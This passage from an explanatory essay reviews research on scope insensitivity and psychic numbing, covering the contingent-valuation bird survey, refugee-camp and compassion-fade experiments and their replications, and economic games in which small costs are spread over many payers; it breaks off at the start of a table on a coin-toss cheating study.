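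One explanation is that people pay for the satisfaction of contributing to something good, which economists call a "warm glow". A household decides what would be a respectable amount to give to a good cause, perhaps $25 or $100, and the cause seems about equally good whether it saves 2,000 birds or 200,000. Arrow and colleagues report that critics came to this view partly because, in many surveys, a large group offers nothing and another group offers a sizeable sum. Giving to charity follows a similar pattern, since most of us give nothing to most charities but at least $10 or $20 to the few we support. The bird survey looks somewhat like this, since 146 of the 855 usable answers were zero and $100 was the most common answer in two of the three groups. But this is weak evidence, because people who don't care about ducks would also answer zero.

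Whether people are paying for the satisfaction of giving matters in court. This "warm glow" may be real, and people may actually pay for it, but an oil company does not take it away from anyone by spilling oil. Arrow and colleagues conclude that the company should not have to compensate people for it.

It is also possible that the shoppers cared about the number but had no way to judge it. Few people know whether 2,000 is a lot of ducks to lose in a year. In his foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Boyle notes that buyers in a real market can see the alternatives, whereas people in the survey had to value one quantity on its own. He cites a comparison by the economists Foster and Mourato in which people who chose among several options responded more to scope than people who valued a single programme. Similarly, the single sick child lost its advantage once students saw both appeals.

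Arrow and colleagues rejected the idea of solving this by showing everyone all three numbers. They feared that it would force people's answers to be consistent without making them more realistic. Someone who has just offered $25 for 2,000 birds would find it hard to offer the same amount for 200,000, regardless of how much they actually value the birds.

A more mundane explanation is that some shoppers may have estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Desvousges and colleagues found many people doing this in early discussion groups during the study's trial runs, so they added a sentence in bold type to steer people back to the value. Any shoppers who still estimated the cost had good reason to ignore the number of birds, because putting the same nets over the same ponds costs the same however many birds would have landed there. Nobody knows how many shoppers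 did this. Some people in the trial runs also worried about children falling into the ponds, so the team added that the ponds were in remote areas.

### The case for the surveys

Defenders of contingent valuation object to the percentages in the booklet. About 8.5 million migratory birds use the flyway, so even the largest of the three losses was only about 2 per cent of them. Someone who cares about the health of the whole population could reasonably conclude that all three losses are negligible, and so answer all three questions the same way. Arrow and colleagues accept that the wording may have had this effect. Desvousges and colleagues had included the percentages because people in an earlier project had often worked them out for themselves when the researchers left them out.

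The objection explains why the answers were equal, but it doesn't easily explain why they were so high. If 2,000 deaths make no difference to the population, someone who cares only about the population should offer close to nothing, but the shoppers offered $80 on average.

Desvousges and colleagues ran a second survey in the same malls, to which the objection does not apply. The researchers asked some people what they would pay for emergency centres at ports that would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from oil spills under 50,000 gallons. They asked others about the same centres plus regional ones, which would also prevent 75 per cent of the damage from larger spills. Neither version made the benefit look negligible, and the larger programme included everything in the smaller one. People offered $144 on average for the smaller programme and $95 for the larger. When other shoppers only had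 to say yes or no to a stated price, the larger programme again did no better. Desvousges expected this survey to attract the most attention, but hardly anyone noticed it.

Both surveys have weaknesses that a careful survey could avoid. People filled in the booklets themselves in about ten minutes, and in the bird survey they had to come up with a dollar figure on their own. Arrow and colleagues recommend long personal interviews in which people vote for or against a programme at a given price, as they might in a local referendum. But a yes-or-no question does not by itself make the answers reliable. In the oil-spill survey, 34 per cent of those offered a price of $1,000 a year agreed to pay it, while only 3 per cent of those who chose their own figure named $1,000 or more.

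In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson, who led the survey on the *Exxon Valdez* damage, says he thinks it unlikely that surveys of this kind typically miss differences in scope. If they did, the problem should appear throughout the research on contingent valuation, not only in a handful of studies that Exxon sponsored. Carson had a stake in the method, but his point is fair, because a bad result from one questionnaire in two malls cannot show that every questionnaire would produce the same.

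In many surveys since then, people have offered to pay more for larger programmes, while in others their offers rose only in some comparisons or not at all. In 2010, Boyle still thought it was difficult to establish whether answers vary with scope. He also thought the bird study had helped the field by leading researchers to describe their programmes more carefully.

### No response, and too small a response

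Passing a scope test is less of an achievement than it sounds. The usual test asks only whether the difference between groups is statistically significant, and with enough people almost any difference will be. Desvousges and colleagues show this with their own data. After adjusting for such things as age and whether people hunted, their preferred model put the average at $59 for 2,000 birds and $71 for 200,000. That difference was not significant. With about 1,000 people in each group it would have been, and the most famous failure in the field would have counted as a pass, although a hundredfold increase in birds had brought in only 20 per cent more money. (Their other model, which fitted the data less well, had a rise from $81 to $123 that was already on the edge of significance.)

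The panel's word was "inadequate", so economists have had to argue about how much response is adequate. In 2012 Desvousges and two other economists proposed criteria, and Chapman and colleagues disputed them four years later. One of the proposals is an adding-up test, which works like this with the birds:

- One group says what it would pay to save 2,000 birds.
- Another group learns that nets already protect those 2,000, and says what it would pay to save 198,000 more.
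- A last group says what it would pay to save all 200,000.

The last group's answer should roughly equal the sum of the other two, with a small correction because people who have already paid for some birds have less money left. The test is useful because it does not assume that every bird is worth the same. If the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 to a household and the next 198,000 only $8, the second group should offer about $8. If it offers another $80, people are giving the same answer regardless of how many birds would be saved.

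Economists also disagree about how to run this check. Whitehead criticized an adding-up test by Desvousges and the same two colleagues, who then accused him of a dozen mistakes. In his reply, Whitehead (2024) admits one, which he says changes none of his conclusions, and argues that most of the others are standard practice.

### When a flat response makes sense

People can have good reasons to offer much less than 100 times as much money for 100 times the benefit. Kahneman found in the 1980s that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. Someone who wants a clean lake to swim in needs only one, so cleaning a hundred more adds little for them. Budgets also limit what people can offer. A household that offers $80 for 2,000 birds cannot offer $8,000 a year for 200,000. An elasticity of 1 is therefore too strict a standard for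 what people say they would pay.

But a gentle decline in value can't explain the bird figures. If we take the averages literally, each of the first 2,000 birds is worth 4 cents to a household, and each of the next 198,000 is worth about a thousandth of that. Arrow and colleagues accept that value diminishes but see no reason for it to fall so abruptly. It is hard to think of a reason when 98 per cent of the birds are never in danger from the ponds. If anything, each further death should matter more as losses begin to threaten the population. A limited budget doesn't explain the pattern either, since most households that can spare $80 could spare somewhat more than $88.

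When people offer the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, something is wrong, but the equal answers don't show which one to correct. People may have offered too little for 200,000 birds or too much for 2,000. Arrow and colleagues doubt that an average household would really pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each of the many kinds of environmental damage that a survey could describe, because the total could exceed its income.

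The appeal to diminishing value is much weaker when the victims are people. Someone in Atlanta may value ducks mainly as a population, which can lose 2,000 members and hardly change. But one person cannot replace another. The last of 200,000 victims loses as much as the first, and saving one does nothing for the next. A donor's gifts may still level off because their budget is limited, even if they count every life equally. But a limited budget is no excuse for someone who only has to judge how bad an outcome is, or which of two programmes does more good.

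## Lives saved in a refugee camp: numbing as numbers grow

In the summer of 1994, more than a million people fled from Rwanda into Zaire, and cholera broke out in their camps. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked students to judge programmes that would bring the refugees clean water. The students had none of their own money at stake. In two of the three studies, every programme saved the same number of lives, but the camp's population varied.

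### The same rescue in two camps

In Study 1, 54 economics students imagined they were officials of a small developing country. They considered four programmes that cost about the same. One would improve roads, one would create jobs, and two would each save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

The students compared the programmes in pairs, but no pair contained both camps. On a scale from −6 to 6, where a positive score meant that students preferred helping the refugees to funding roads or jobs, the small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. Nearly all the students then confirmed that the two refugee programmes would save the same number of people. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked where it was better to save them, 44 per cent still chose the small camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent chose the large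 one.

There can be good reasons to choose the small camp. Handing out scarce water to 250,000 desperate people might start a riot, and refugees who recover might catch cholera again in a crowded camp. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, and several of them gave it as a reason to help the large camp.

In Study 2, 162 students read that a small country could send a plane with water-purifying equipment, which would keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. They judged eight versions of the plan. In a small camp, the plane would raise the supply of clean water from 5 to 50 per cent of what the sick needed, or from 50 to 95 per cent. In a large camp, it would raise the supply from 5 to 7 per cent, or from 93 to 95 per cent. The equipment was either certain to work or had a 60 per cent chance of working.

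On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent the plane to a small camp 93 per cent of the time and to a large camp 59 per cent of the time. The chance that the equipment would work mattered much less. Lowering it from 100 to 60 per cent removes two-fifths of the lives that the plane can be expected to save, but the average rating fell only from 5.67 to 5.33. (These figures leave out the 17 per cent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp, since they had a good reason to prefer it.)

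### Ten million dollars for a treatment

In Study 3, another 165 students imagined chairing a medical charity. Three institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment, each for a different disease. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. The students stated the minimum number of lives each treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

If every life counts the same, the minimum number of lives saved should not depend on the disease. Only 28 per cent of the students gave the same number for every disease. Another 65 per cent set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000 lives from the rarest disease to the most common. In effect, they would pay about $1,100 per life for the rarest disease and $100 per life for the most common. The students who gave the same number for every disease set a far lower minimum,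 with a median of 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

Some of the 65 per cent may have been judging the quality of the treatment, since a drug that saves 9,000 of 15,000 patients works better than one that saves 9,000 of 290,000. The students also had no way of knowing how many lives $10 million usually saves.

The same students then learned what each treatment would achieve, and ranked the three.

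| Deaths a year without the treatment | Deaths a year with it | Lives saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 145,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 270,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

This time 60 per cent ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved and only 16 per cent by the share saved. The students could now compare the treatments side by side and had the results in front of them. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think both changes helped, but the study cannot separate their effects.

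### A curve for lives

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues explain their results by comparing lives with light and sound. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice changes in relative terms, so a lamp that brightens a dark room makes no visible difference in sunlight. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later described many sensations with a power function, in which the strength of a sensation equals that of the stimulus raised to an exponent, usually below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright.

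Suppose the same exponent holds for lives, so the value of *N* lives is the square root of *N*. A hundred times as many lives are then valued only ten times as much, an elasticity of 0.5.

The curve also makes a rescue of fixed size shrink against a larger background. Let the badness of a disaster be the square root of the number of deaths, and let the value of a rescue be the amount by which it lowers that figure. Saving 1,000 people then has these values:

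| Deaths without the rescue | Badness without it | Badness with it | Value of saving 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 5.1 |
| 100,000 | 316.2 | 314.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000.0 | 999.5 | 0.5 |

Under psychophysical numbing, saving 1,000 people counts more than 60 times as much when nobody else is in danger as when a million people are. The order of rescue also matters, because reducing the death toll from 1,000 to zero is worth about six times as much as reducing it from 10,000 to 9,000. In Study 2, the students did rate the plane slightly higher when it arrived late in the relief effort (5.73) than early (5.27), but they were no more willing to send it.

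Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a similar bend into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under uncertainty. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues regard the bend as a flaw when lives are at stake. They hold that in most circumstances "a life is a life", so saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100, no matter how many others remain in danger.

How strongly the curve bends seems to depend on how the numbers are presented. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which people's impressions of war death tolls followed an exponent of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When people saw the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, almost exactly proportional. This suggests that the bend doesn't come from a fixed limit on what people can grasp, since a change of units would not remove such a limit.

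### Percentages instead of lives

Students who looked only at percentages would also have favoured the small camp, because 4,500 people are 41 per cent of 11,000 but less than 2 per cent of 250,000. Fechner thought that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. This explanation is hard to separate from the curve because, on a logarithmic curve, the value of a rescue depends only on the percentage of threatened people it saves.

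But there is some evidence that percentages have an effect of their own. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) describes an experiment in which some students rated an airport safety measure that would save 150 lives, while others rated one that would save 98 per cent of 150 lives, which is 147. The second measure got more support, even when the figure was lowered to 85 per cent. Slovic argues that 150 lives is hard to judge on its own, whereas 98 per cent is obviously close to the best possible result. The curve can explain this result only if the students who read "150 lives" imagined far more than 150 people at risk.

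Study 2 also suggests that the students looked at percentages. If 1,500 people were 2 per cent of the sick in a large camp, it had about 75,000 sick people, compared with about 3,300 in a small camp. Once a large camp had 93 per cent of the water it needed, only about 5,000 sick people still went without, not many more than the 3,200 in a small camp with 5 per cent of its water. On the square-root curve, the value of sending the plane is similar for these two camps, about 11 for the large one and 15 for the small one. Yet the students marked down the large camps just as much when the water was nearly sufficient as when there was hardly any. They seem to have compared a gain of 2 percentage points with a gain of 45. They could read those percentages in the scenarios, while the figure of 1,500 lives came from the introduction.

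### When others repeated the camp studies

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated Studies 1 and 2 with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They ran Study 1 three times and got the reverse of the original result each time. People preferred the programme in the large camp, which saved a smaller proportion of lives. Ziano and colleagues call this psychophysical sensitization. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were .06, .21 and .13, compared with .14 in the original, so one reversal was larger than the original effect and another was about the same size.

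Study 2 replicated both times. People again saw more benefit in saving the same number of lives in a small camp than in a large one, with a partial eta squared of .62 in one replication and .24 in the other, compared with .55 in the original. FORRT lists the overall outcome as mixed, but the results split by design, with all the failures in one and both successes in the other.

The two designs differ in many ways, and Ziano and colleagues discuss how people compare the programmes, what they know, their ideology and whether they put their own country first. Percentages may partly explain the different results. Every scenario in the original Study 2 gave them, while people in Study 1 had to work them out. People in Study 1 also weighed refugees abroad against roads and jobs at home, and a camp of 250,000 may have seemed a better reason to spend money abroad than a camp of 11,000. If so, a larger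 camp can make a rescue look more urgent as well as less effective. Numbing would then be a reliable result when people see what share of a problem a programme will solve, but not a general law about how they value lives.

### From a weaker response to a falling one

Slovic's essay asks why people and governments have repeatedly ignored genocide. In all of 2004, while militias in the Darfur region of Sudan were killing people and burning villages, the American network ABC gave the subject 18 minutes on its nightly news, NBC five and CBS three. Slovic argues that psychophysical numbing cannot fully explain such indifference. On that curve, each death adds less, but more deaths are always worse, so the strong response to the first deaths lasts as the toll rises. He therefore proposes another curve, on which feeling is strongest for a single victim, starts to fall with the second, and eventually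 collapses.

This is psychic numbing in its strongest form. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the term for survivors of Hiroshima, who said they soon "ceased to feel". Numbness protected them from the horrors they were seeing. Slovic applies the idea to people who read about distant deaths in a newspaper and may never have felt much about them.

The evidence supports the conclusion only weakly. Slovic relies mainly on what students gave to one, two or eight children, and he accepts that every genocide also presents political and military obstacles. Two of his main examples, the experiments with Rokia and with the eight sick children, did not hold up in larger replications. Donors also gave more than $1 billion after the Asian tsunami of December 2004, despite the very large number of victims. Slovic credits the vivid news coverage. He may be right, but that would mean that a large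 number of victims does not by itself stop people from feeling for them.

His practical advice is sounder than the curve. He wants laws and institutions that respond to mass killing, so that the response does not depend on anyone's emotions. This makes sense even if people's feelings merely fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

### One child or two

In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues tested whether the decline begins with the second victim. Swedish students read about Rokia, about a boy called Moussa, or about both. In one experiment, 208 students said how much they would give out of 70 kronor. They said they would give an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to two. In another, 168 students could donate money they had just earned, and they gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two.

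The effect is much smaller with real money (*d* of about 0.26) than with imaginary money (about 0.86). The result with real money is significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about .10.

Västfjäll and colleagues then asked 107 students to give to one, two and eight children in turn. The average donation fell from 24.9 to 23.4 to 21.3 kronor, a statistically reliable decline but an elasticity of only about −0.08. This is much closer to ignoring the number of children than to abandoning the larger group, although each of the eight children would have received less than 3 kronor.

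While the students looked at the pictures, electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle that people use to smile. Västfjäll and colleagues treat this activity as a sign of pleasant feeling. It was highest when the students saw a single child, and students with more activity tended to give more. Activity in a muscle that people use to frown did not change reliably with the number of children. So the feeling that declined was a pleasant one, such as affection for the child or satisfaction at the thought of helping. These measurements do not show that donors become indifferent to suffering, although the term "compassion fade" may suggest it.

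The decline also depended on how Västfjäll and colleagues presented the children. In a study of 131 students with imaginary money, offers fell from 31.8 kronor for one child to 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but rose to 32.1 for eight siblings shown in a single photograph. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had only about 26 students. The result fits the idea that people respond to a family as they would to one person. However, students also thought the eight siblings needed help more than the eight unrelated children did, which could explain the result more simply.

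In a last study, which concerned deaths instead of donations, students chose between two plans for a leaking chemical train. Under the first, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal probability. Under the second, either 150 people or nobody would die, also with equal probability, and about half the students chose it. When the better outcome of the second plan was changed so that one named engineer would die, only 34 per cent chose it, although the expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. Västfjäll and colleagues see this as a reluctance to sacrifice an identified person. But the engineer's death also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had given as their reason for choosing the second plan. An unnamed engineer's death might have had the same effect, but the study did not test this.

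### Which feeling fades

In *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), Butts and colleagues combined 41 studies of compassion fade, with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. On average, people intended to give less help to larger groups, and did give less. This is better evidence than any one of the small experiments, but the average effect may still be tiny, since even a *d* of 0.04 would be statistically significant in a single experiment of that size. As with the identified victim effect, publication bias may also have exaggerated the average.

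Butts and colleagues also found that as the group of victims grew, people expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would make less difference. Their concern for the victims did not fall significantly. Lunt's (2016) dissertation, which combined 40 articles, had similarly found that identifying victims and changing the size of the group affected how much people helped, but not their empathetic attitudes.

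If this is right, "compassion fade" is a misleading name. Donors may care as much about eight children as about one but expect a $5 gift to achieve less. They are often right when the money has to be split among more people, and the same "drop in the bucket" problem complicates the comparison between Rokia and the famine figures. Västfjäll and colleagues disagree about the reason. In their experiment with imaginary money, students did think a gift for two children was less likely to make a real difference, but pleasant feeling explained the smaller offers and this belief did not.

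Outside the laboratory, however, donations have been found to rise with the number of people in need, up to a point. Meier, in *Compassion for all*, studied GoFundMe, a website where people raise money for themselves or others and visitors can see many appeals at once. Each additional person who would benefit raised the total by about $25 and the average donation by about 50 cents, according to a summary from ERNOP (2025), a European network of researchers who study philanthropy. Giving peaked at six people and then declined. Larger groups may simply have more friends and relatives who donate, but Meier's explanation is that people pay more attention to numbers when they can compare appeals. Kogut and Ritov's students likewise no longer favoured the single child once they saw both appeals.

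### Unable to feel, or unwilling

Slovic and Västfjäll think people have a limited capacity for feeling, so that a group cannot move them as one person does. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argue instead that people could feel more for a group but stop themselves because they expect the feeling to overwhelm them or cost them money. In a preliminary study, 61 students rated how expensive it would be to help children from Darfur. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.31 for one child and 4.47 for eight. Cameron and Payne also counted 22 earlier studies in which compassion did not grow with the number of victims, 15 of which had asked for a donation.

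If people suppress compassion to save money, their compassion should not fall when they don't expect to be asked to give. In Experiment 1, 120 students read about one child or eight. Some expected to report only their feelings, while others also expected to say how much they would give. Students who expected the request felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while the other students felt more compassion for eight.

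Two further experiments tested the role of suppression. In Experiment 2, only students who were good at controlling their emotions felt less for the group. In Experiment 3, Cameron and Payne told some students to dampen their feelings and others to let them come. Only those told to dampen their feelings had less compassion for the group. Experiment 3 shows that suppression can produce the effect, but not that people suppress their feelings without being told to.

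The students in these two experiments also reported their feelings second by second. Their compassion for the group stayed lower from the start, rather than rising and then falling. Cameron and Payne conclude that people block the feeling in advance. However, the same pattern would appear if groups never moved people much, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Västfjäll and colleagues doubt that people would suppress a pleasant feeling to escape distress. In their studies, negative feeling did not fall as the number of children rose, and the loss of positive feeling predicted smaller donations. But they asked how people felt about donating, while Cameron and Payne asked about sympathy and compassion for the children, so the two teams may have measured different things.

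*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated Experiment 1 online with 1,177 Americans. People felt *more* compassion for eight children than for one (*d* of about 0.28), whether or not they expected a request for money. The amounts they said they would give did not differ reliably. Slovic and Västfjäll, who were on the team, had a stake in the rival explanation, but the result doesn't support that one either, because compassion rose with the number of children instead of declining.

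The replication is weaker as a test of suppression, because the instructions hardly changed what people expected. About 67 per cent of those who had read that a request was coming said they had expected one, but so did about 59 per cent of the others. Hagman and colleagues therefore also compared people by what they said they had expected. Those who had expected a request felt slightly more compassion, not less, regardless of the number of children. But people answered this question after rating their feelings, and may have misremembered what they had expected. A better test would need people who do not expect to be asked for money. This is difficult to arrange with photographs of children in a war zone, because most adults have seen such pictures in charity appeals.

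## One person gains and many pay a little: experiments on dispersed costs

People may count victims more carefully when they cause the loss themselves. A reviewer who approves the billing plan takes a dollar from each of a million customers, whereas a donor who ignores an appeal leaves the children no worse off than they were. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) tested this in *One, Two, Many*, using games in which one or two people gain and every member of a group pays. They varied only the number of people who pay. Participants kept providing the benefit even when it cost the group far more than it was worth, whether or not they gained from it themselves.

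### Forty people pay for one

The same team had already run a smaller version of the experiment. Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014), in *Us and Them*, recruited 383 students at the University of Munich to play online for tokens worth 50 euro cents each. Each game has a decider, a receiver and a group of payers. The receiver starts with 5 tokens and everyone else with 15, so there is a reason to help the receiver. The decider chooses a number of units, *x*, from 0 to 10, and the players end up with:

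- decider: 15 + *ax*
- receiver: 5 + *bx*
- each payer: 15 − *cx*

The letters *a*, *b* and *c* stand for what one unit brings or costs each person, and their values vary from game to game. Each student faced 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers, and this number stayed the same in all their games. Every student made choices for twelve games as if they were the decider. The researchers then drew one game and one decider per group at random and paid everyone according to that decider's choice.

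In the simplest game, *a* is 0 and both *b* and *c* are 1. The decider's payoff never changes, while each unit gives the receiver one token and takes one from every payer. With one payer, students provided 4.98 units on average, which leaves the receiver and the payer with about 10 tokens each. With three payers, they provided about a third less. Adding more payers made no further difference, as students provided 3.32 units with six payers and 3.40 with forty.

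In the 2017 study, which had 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers, provision followed the same pattern, falling between one payer and four and then staying level. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) gives the figures for a game with 32 payers in which the decider gains as much as the receiver. The table compares them with those from the simplest game from Munich.

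| | 32 payers, decider gains too (2017 study) | 40 payers, decider gains nothing (Munich) |
|---|---|---|
| Average units provided | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gain to the decider | 5.6 | 0 |
| Gain to the receiver | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Loss to each payer | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Loss to all payers together | 179.2 | 136.0 |
| Net loss to the group | 168.0 | 132.6 |

In Munich, then, the average decider gave the receiver €1.70 by a choice that cost the payers €68.

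### Selfish, fair or efficient

Economists usually explain choices in such games by three motives. Selfish people maximise their own payoff, people with "maximin" preferences raise the payoff of whoever has least, and people who care about efficiency maximise the total. Schumacher and colleagues labelled each Munich student as the type whose choices were closest to the student's own in four dictator games, in which the decider pays for the receiver's benefit and the payers lose nothing. A selfish decider always provides nothing. A maximin decider provides between 3 and 7 units, depending on the game. An efficiency-minded decider provides all 10 if the receiver gains more than the decider pays, and none otherwise. The labels are loose. Only a third of all students gave nothing in every dictator game, so nearly half of those labelled selfish must have given something.

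The types provided these average amounts in the simplest game:

| Type | Share of students | 1 payer | 3 payers | 6 payers | 40 payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 61% | 4.88 | 3.52 | 3.32 | 2.94 |
| Maximin | 32% | 5.00 | 3.69 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Efficiency | 8% | 5.63 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 1.60 |

Selfishness cannot explain these choices, because the decider has nothing to gain. It also does not fit the games in which the decider earns a token per unit, where a purely selfish decider would provide all 10 units however many people pay. Students of the selfish type provided 8.17 units with one payer, 7.26 with three, 6.96 with six and 6.49 with forty. They gave up some of their own money to spare the payers, but hardly more when there were forty payers than when there were six.

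Concern for the worst off explains the results better. In the simplest game, a decider with this concern would provide 5 units regardless of the number of payers, and the maximin students came fairly close to that. But it does not explain why the average fell when the number of payers rose from one to three. It also implies that deciders should provide fewer units when each unit is worth more to the receiver, who then catches up with the others sooner, but the students provided more.

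A more serious objection, though the data count against it, is that a flat average can arise even if no student both cares about the payers and ignores their number. If every student were a pure type, the efficiency types would stop providing the benefit as soon as the group began to lose by it, and everyone else would carry on as before. The average would then drop once and stay level, as it did. But there were so few efficiency types that they account for only about a quarter of the drop between one payer and three. The rest came from students who, as pure types, would have had no reason to respond.

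### When the same cost falls on more people

In the games so far, each additional payer adds to the total loss. *Us and Them* (Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2013), an earlier draft of the Munich paper, also reports two games in which each unit costs the payers 1.5 tokens in total. In one game a single payer loses all 1.5 tokens, and in the other six payers lose a quarter of a token each. The decider earns half a token per unit.

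Students were more willing to impose a cost when it was spread over more people. In one game they provided 5.16 units when there was one payer and 6.53 when there were six. In the other they provided 5.03 and 6.38. Both increases were about 27 per cent. In the first game, a single payer therefore lost 7.7 tokens, while six payers together lost 9.8.

But this result alone does not show that students failed to add up the losses, because a decider who wants to protect whoever has least can reasonably provide more when no payer loses much. Only the maximin students, who have this motive, increased their provision by a statistically reliable amount. In more extreme comparisons with forty payers, all three types provided more. These games resemble the billing plan more closely than the others, because each loss is small compared with what the gainers receive.

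### A weight that stops growing

To examine individual behaviour, the 2017 study used a series of decisions in which either only the decider or only the receiver benefited. According to Schumacher and colleagues, about 40 per cent of participants were not completely selfish but ignored the number of payers when only the decider gained. About as many did so when only the receiver gained, and around 65 per cent did so in at least one of the two situations. This last figure is the source of the "up to two thirds" in *One, two, many* (2016), Goethe University Frankfurt's short notice about the study.

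Schumacher and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between the two groups, which is hard to reconcile with that total. If two groups of 40 per cent together cover 65 per cent of people, they overlap in only 15 per cent, about what chance would produce. If membership in the two groups had a correlation of 0.63, the groups would together cover only about half of the participants. The correlation may refer to something other than membership, but if it doesn't, two thirds is too high. Either way, 40 per cent is the safer figure for any one kind of decision.

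The Munich paper contains a formula for what "insensitive to group size" means. Let *D*, *R* and *P* be the final payoffs of the decider, the receiver and each of the *n* payers. Slightly rearranged, and with square roots to make an extra token matter less to people who already have more, the decider tries to make this sum as large as possible:

α√*D* + ½(1 − α)√*R* + *w*(*n*)√*P*

Here α is the weight on the decider's own payoff, and *w*(*n*) is the weight on the payers as a group. A single payer has the same weight as the receiver. If the decider counted everyone equally, forty payers would have forty times that weight. If the decider is insensitive to group size, *w*(*n*) rises a little at first and then levels off.

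The formula gives the number of people the payers counted for. In the simplest game, the decider's best choice is the amount that makes √(*P*/*R*) equal to *w*(*n*)/*w*(1). With one payer that amount is 5 units, and the students provided 4.98. With forty payers they provided 3.40, which leaves each payer with 11.6 tokens and the receiver with 8.4. The square root of 11.6/8.4 is about 1.18, so forty payers counted for about as much as 1.18 payers. If even three payers had counted as three, the students would have provided nothing. This calculation treats the average as if it were one person's choice, and a curve other than the square root would change the figure. For most of the range of curves that are plausible given earlier experiments, the figure is between 1.1 and 1.4.

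Schumacher and colleagues suspect that people put themselves in the position of one typical payer because nobody can imagine being a whole group. Kahneman gave a similar explanation for the Atlanta shoppers, who may have pictured a single bird covered in oil. The experiments did not test this explanation. Some participants may also have ignored the number of people affected on principle. Schumacher and colleagues cite a survey that asked whether a poor person should lose £1 so that each of a number of rich people could gain £100. About half of the respondents said no, however many rich people there were. They had noticed the number and thought it irrelevant. Experiments can't determine whether they were right, because that is a moral question.

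### Kind to one person, expensive for the rest

Someone who puts the same weights on other people's payoffs can be generous in one game and destructive in another. In a dictator game with one poor receiver, a decider who cares about that person gives away some tokens. When many people pay, each loses little and the weight the decider puts on the group no longer grows with its size, so the same decider approves large total losses. In the 2017 study, about a quarter of the people who gave most generously in the dictator games also took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and dispersed.

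Schumacher and colleagues illustrate this with someone who gives to charity and evades tax. If she hides €1,000 in a country with a million other taxpayers, each of them loses a tenth of a cent. In the formula, the harm she counts is *w*(*n*) multiplied by the harm to one taxpayer. If *w*(*n*) rises in proportion to *n*, she counts the whole €1,000. If it levels off, she counts little more than a tenth of a cent, so the harm has almost no effect on her decision.

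Tax evasion is not an ideal example, because people who favour themselves over strangers might evade tax even if they counted every taxpayer in full. A case where the decider gains nothing is clearer. Suppose a clerk can waive a poor customer's €100 fee only by a change that costs a million other customers a cent each. The change costs them €10,000 in total, but a clerk who counts them as only one or two people sees €100 of help and a cent or two of harm.

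Carlos Alós-Ferrer and two colleagues found a similar contrast with larger sums. In their experiment, 640 students played standard games in pairs, such as dividing €10 with a stranger. Half of the students could also rob 16 other participants, taking nothing, a tenth, a third or half of those participants' earnings. The maximum was about €100. According to *Selfish to the Masses*, an account of the research for general readers, more than half of the robbers took the maximum, over 80 per cent took at least a third, and almost everyone took something. The same students were mostly generous in the paired games.

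This "Big Robber" game always had 16 victims, so it does not show that the robbers ignored the number of victims. The robbery also wastes nothing, since the robber gains exactly what the victims lose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain the robbers' behaviour by inequality aversion. Someone who keeps all 10 units in a dictator game has 100 per cent of the money and the other person has none, a difference of 100 percentage points. If 17 people have 10 units each and one takes half from each of the other 16, the robber has 90 of the 170 units, or 53 per cent, and each victim has 3 per cent. The difference is only 50 points, and the gain is 80 units instead of 10. A person who dislikes inequality but also likes money could therefore share with one person and still rob 16. This explains the robbers well, but it cannot explain why the deciders in Munich imposed losses on forty people when they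 had nothing to gain.

### Lying at the expense of four people

Players in these games break no rules. *Careful Cheating* (Amir, Kogut and Bereby-Meyer, 2016) tested whether people also lie more readily when a group bears the cost. Undergraduates predicted the results of 20 coin tosses, tossed the coin themselves and reported how many predictions were right. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest students should average 10. Each correct prediction they reported earned 2 shekels (about 50 cents) at the expense of either one opponent or four. One student in ten received the money.

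In two of the three studies, each opponent lost either half a shekel or 2 shekels per reported success, and in the third the loss was always 2 shekels. Some students who faced a group learned only what the group would lose in total, and others also learned what each member would lose.

| Study | Students | One opponent | Four opponents, total loss stated | Four opponents, total and individual loss stated |
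|---|---|---|---|---|
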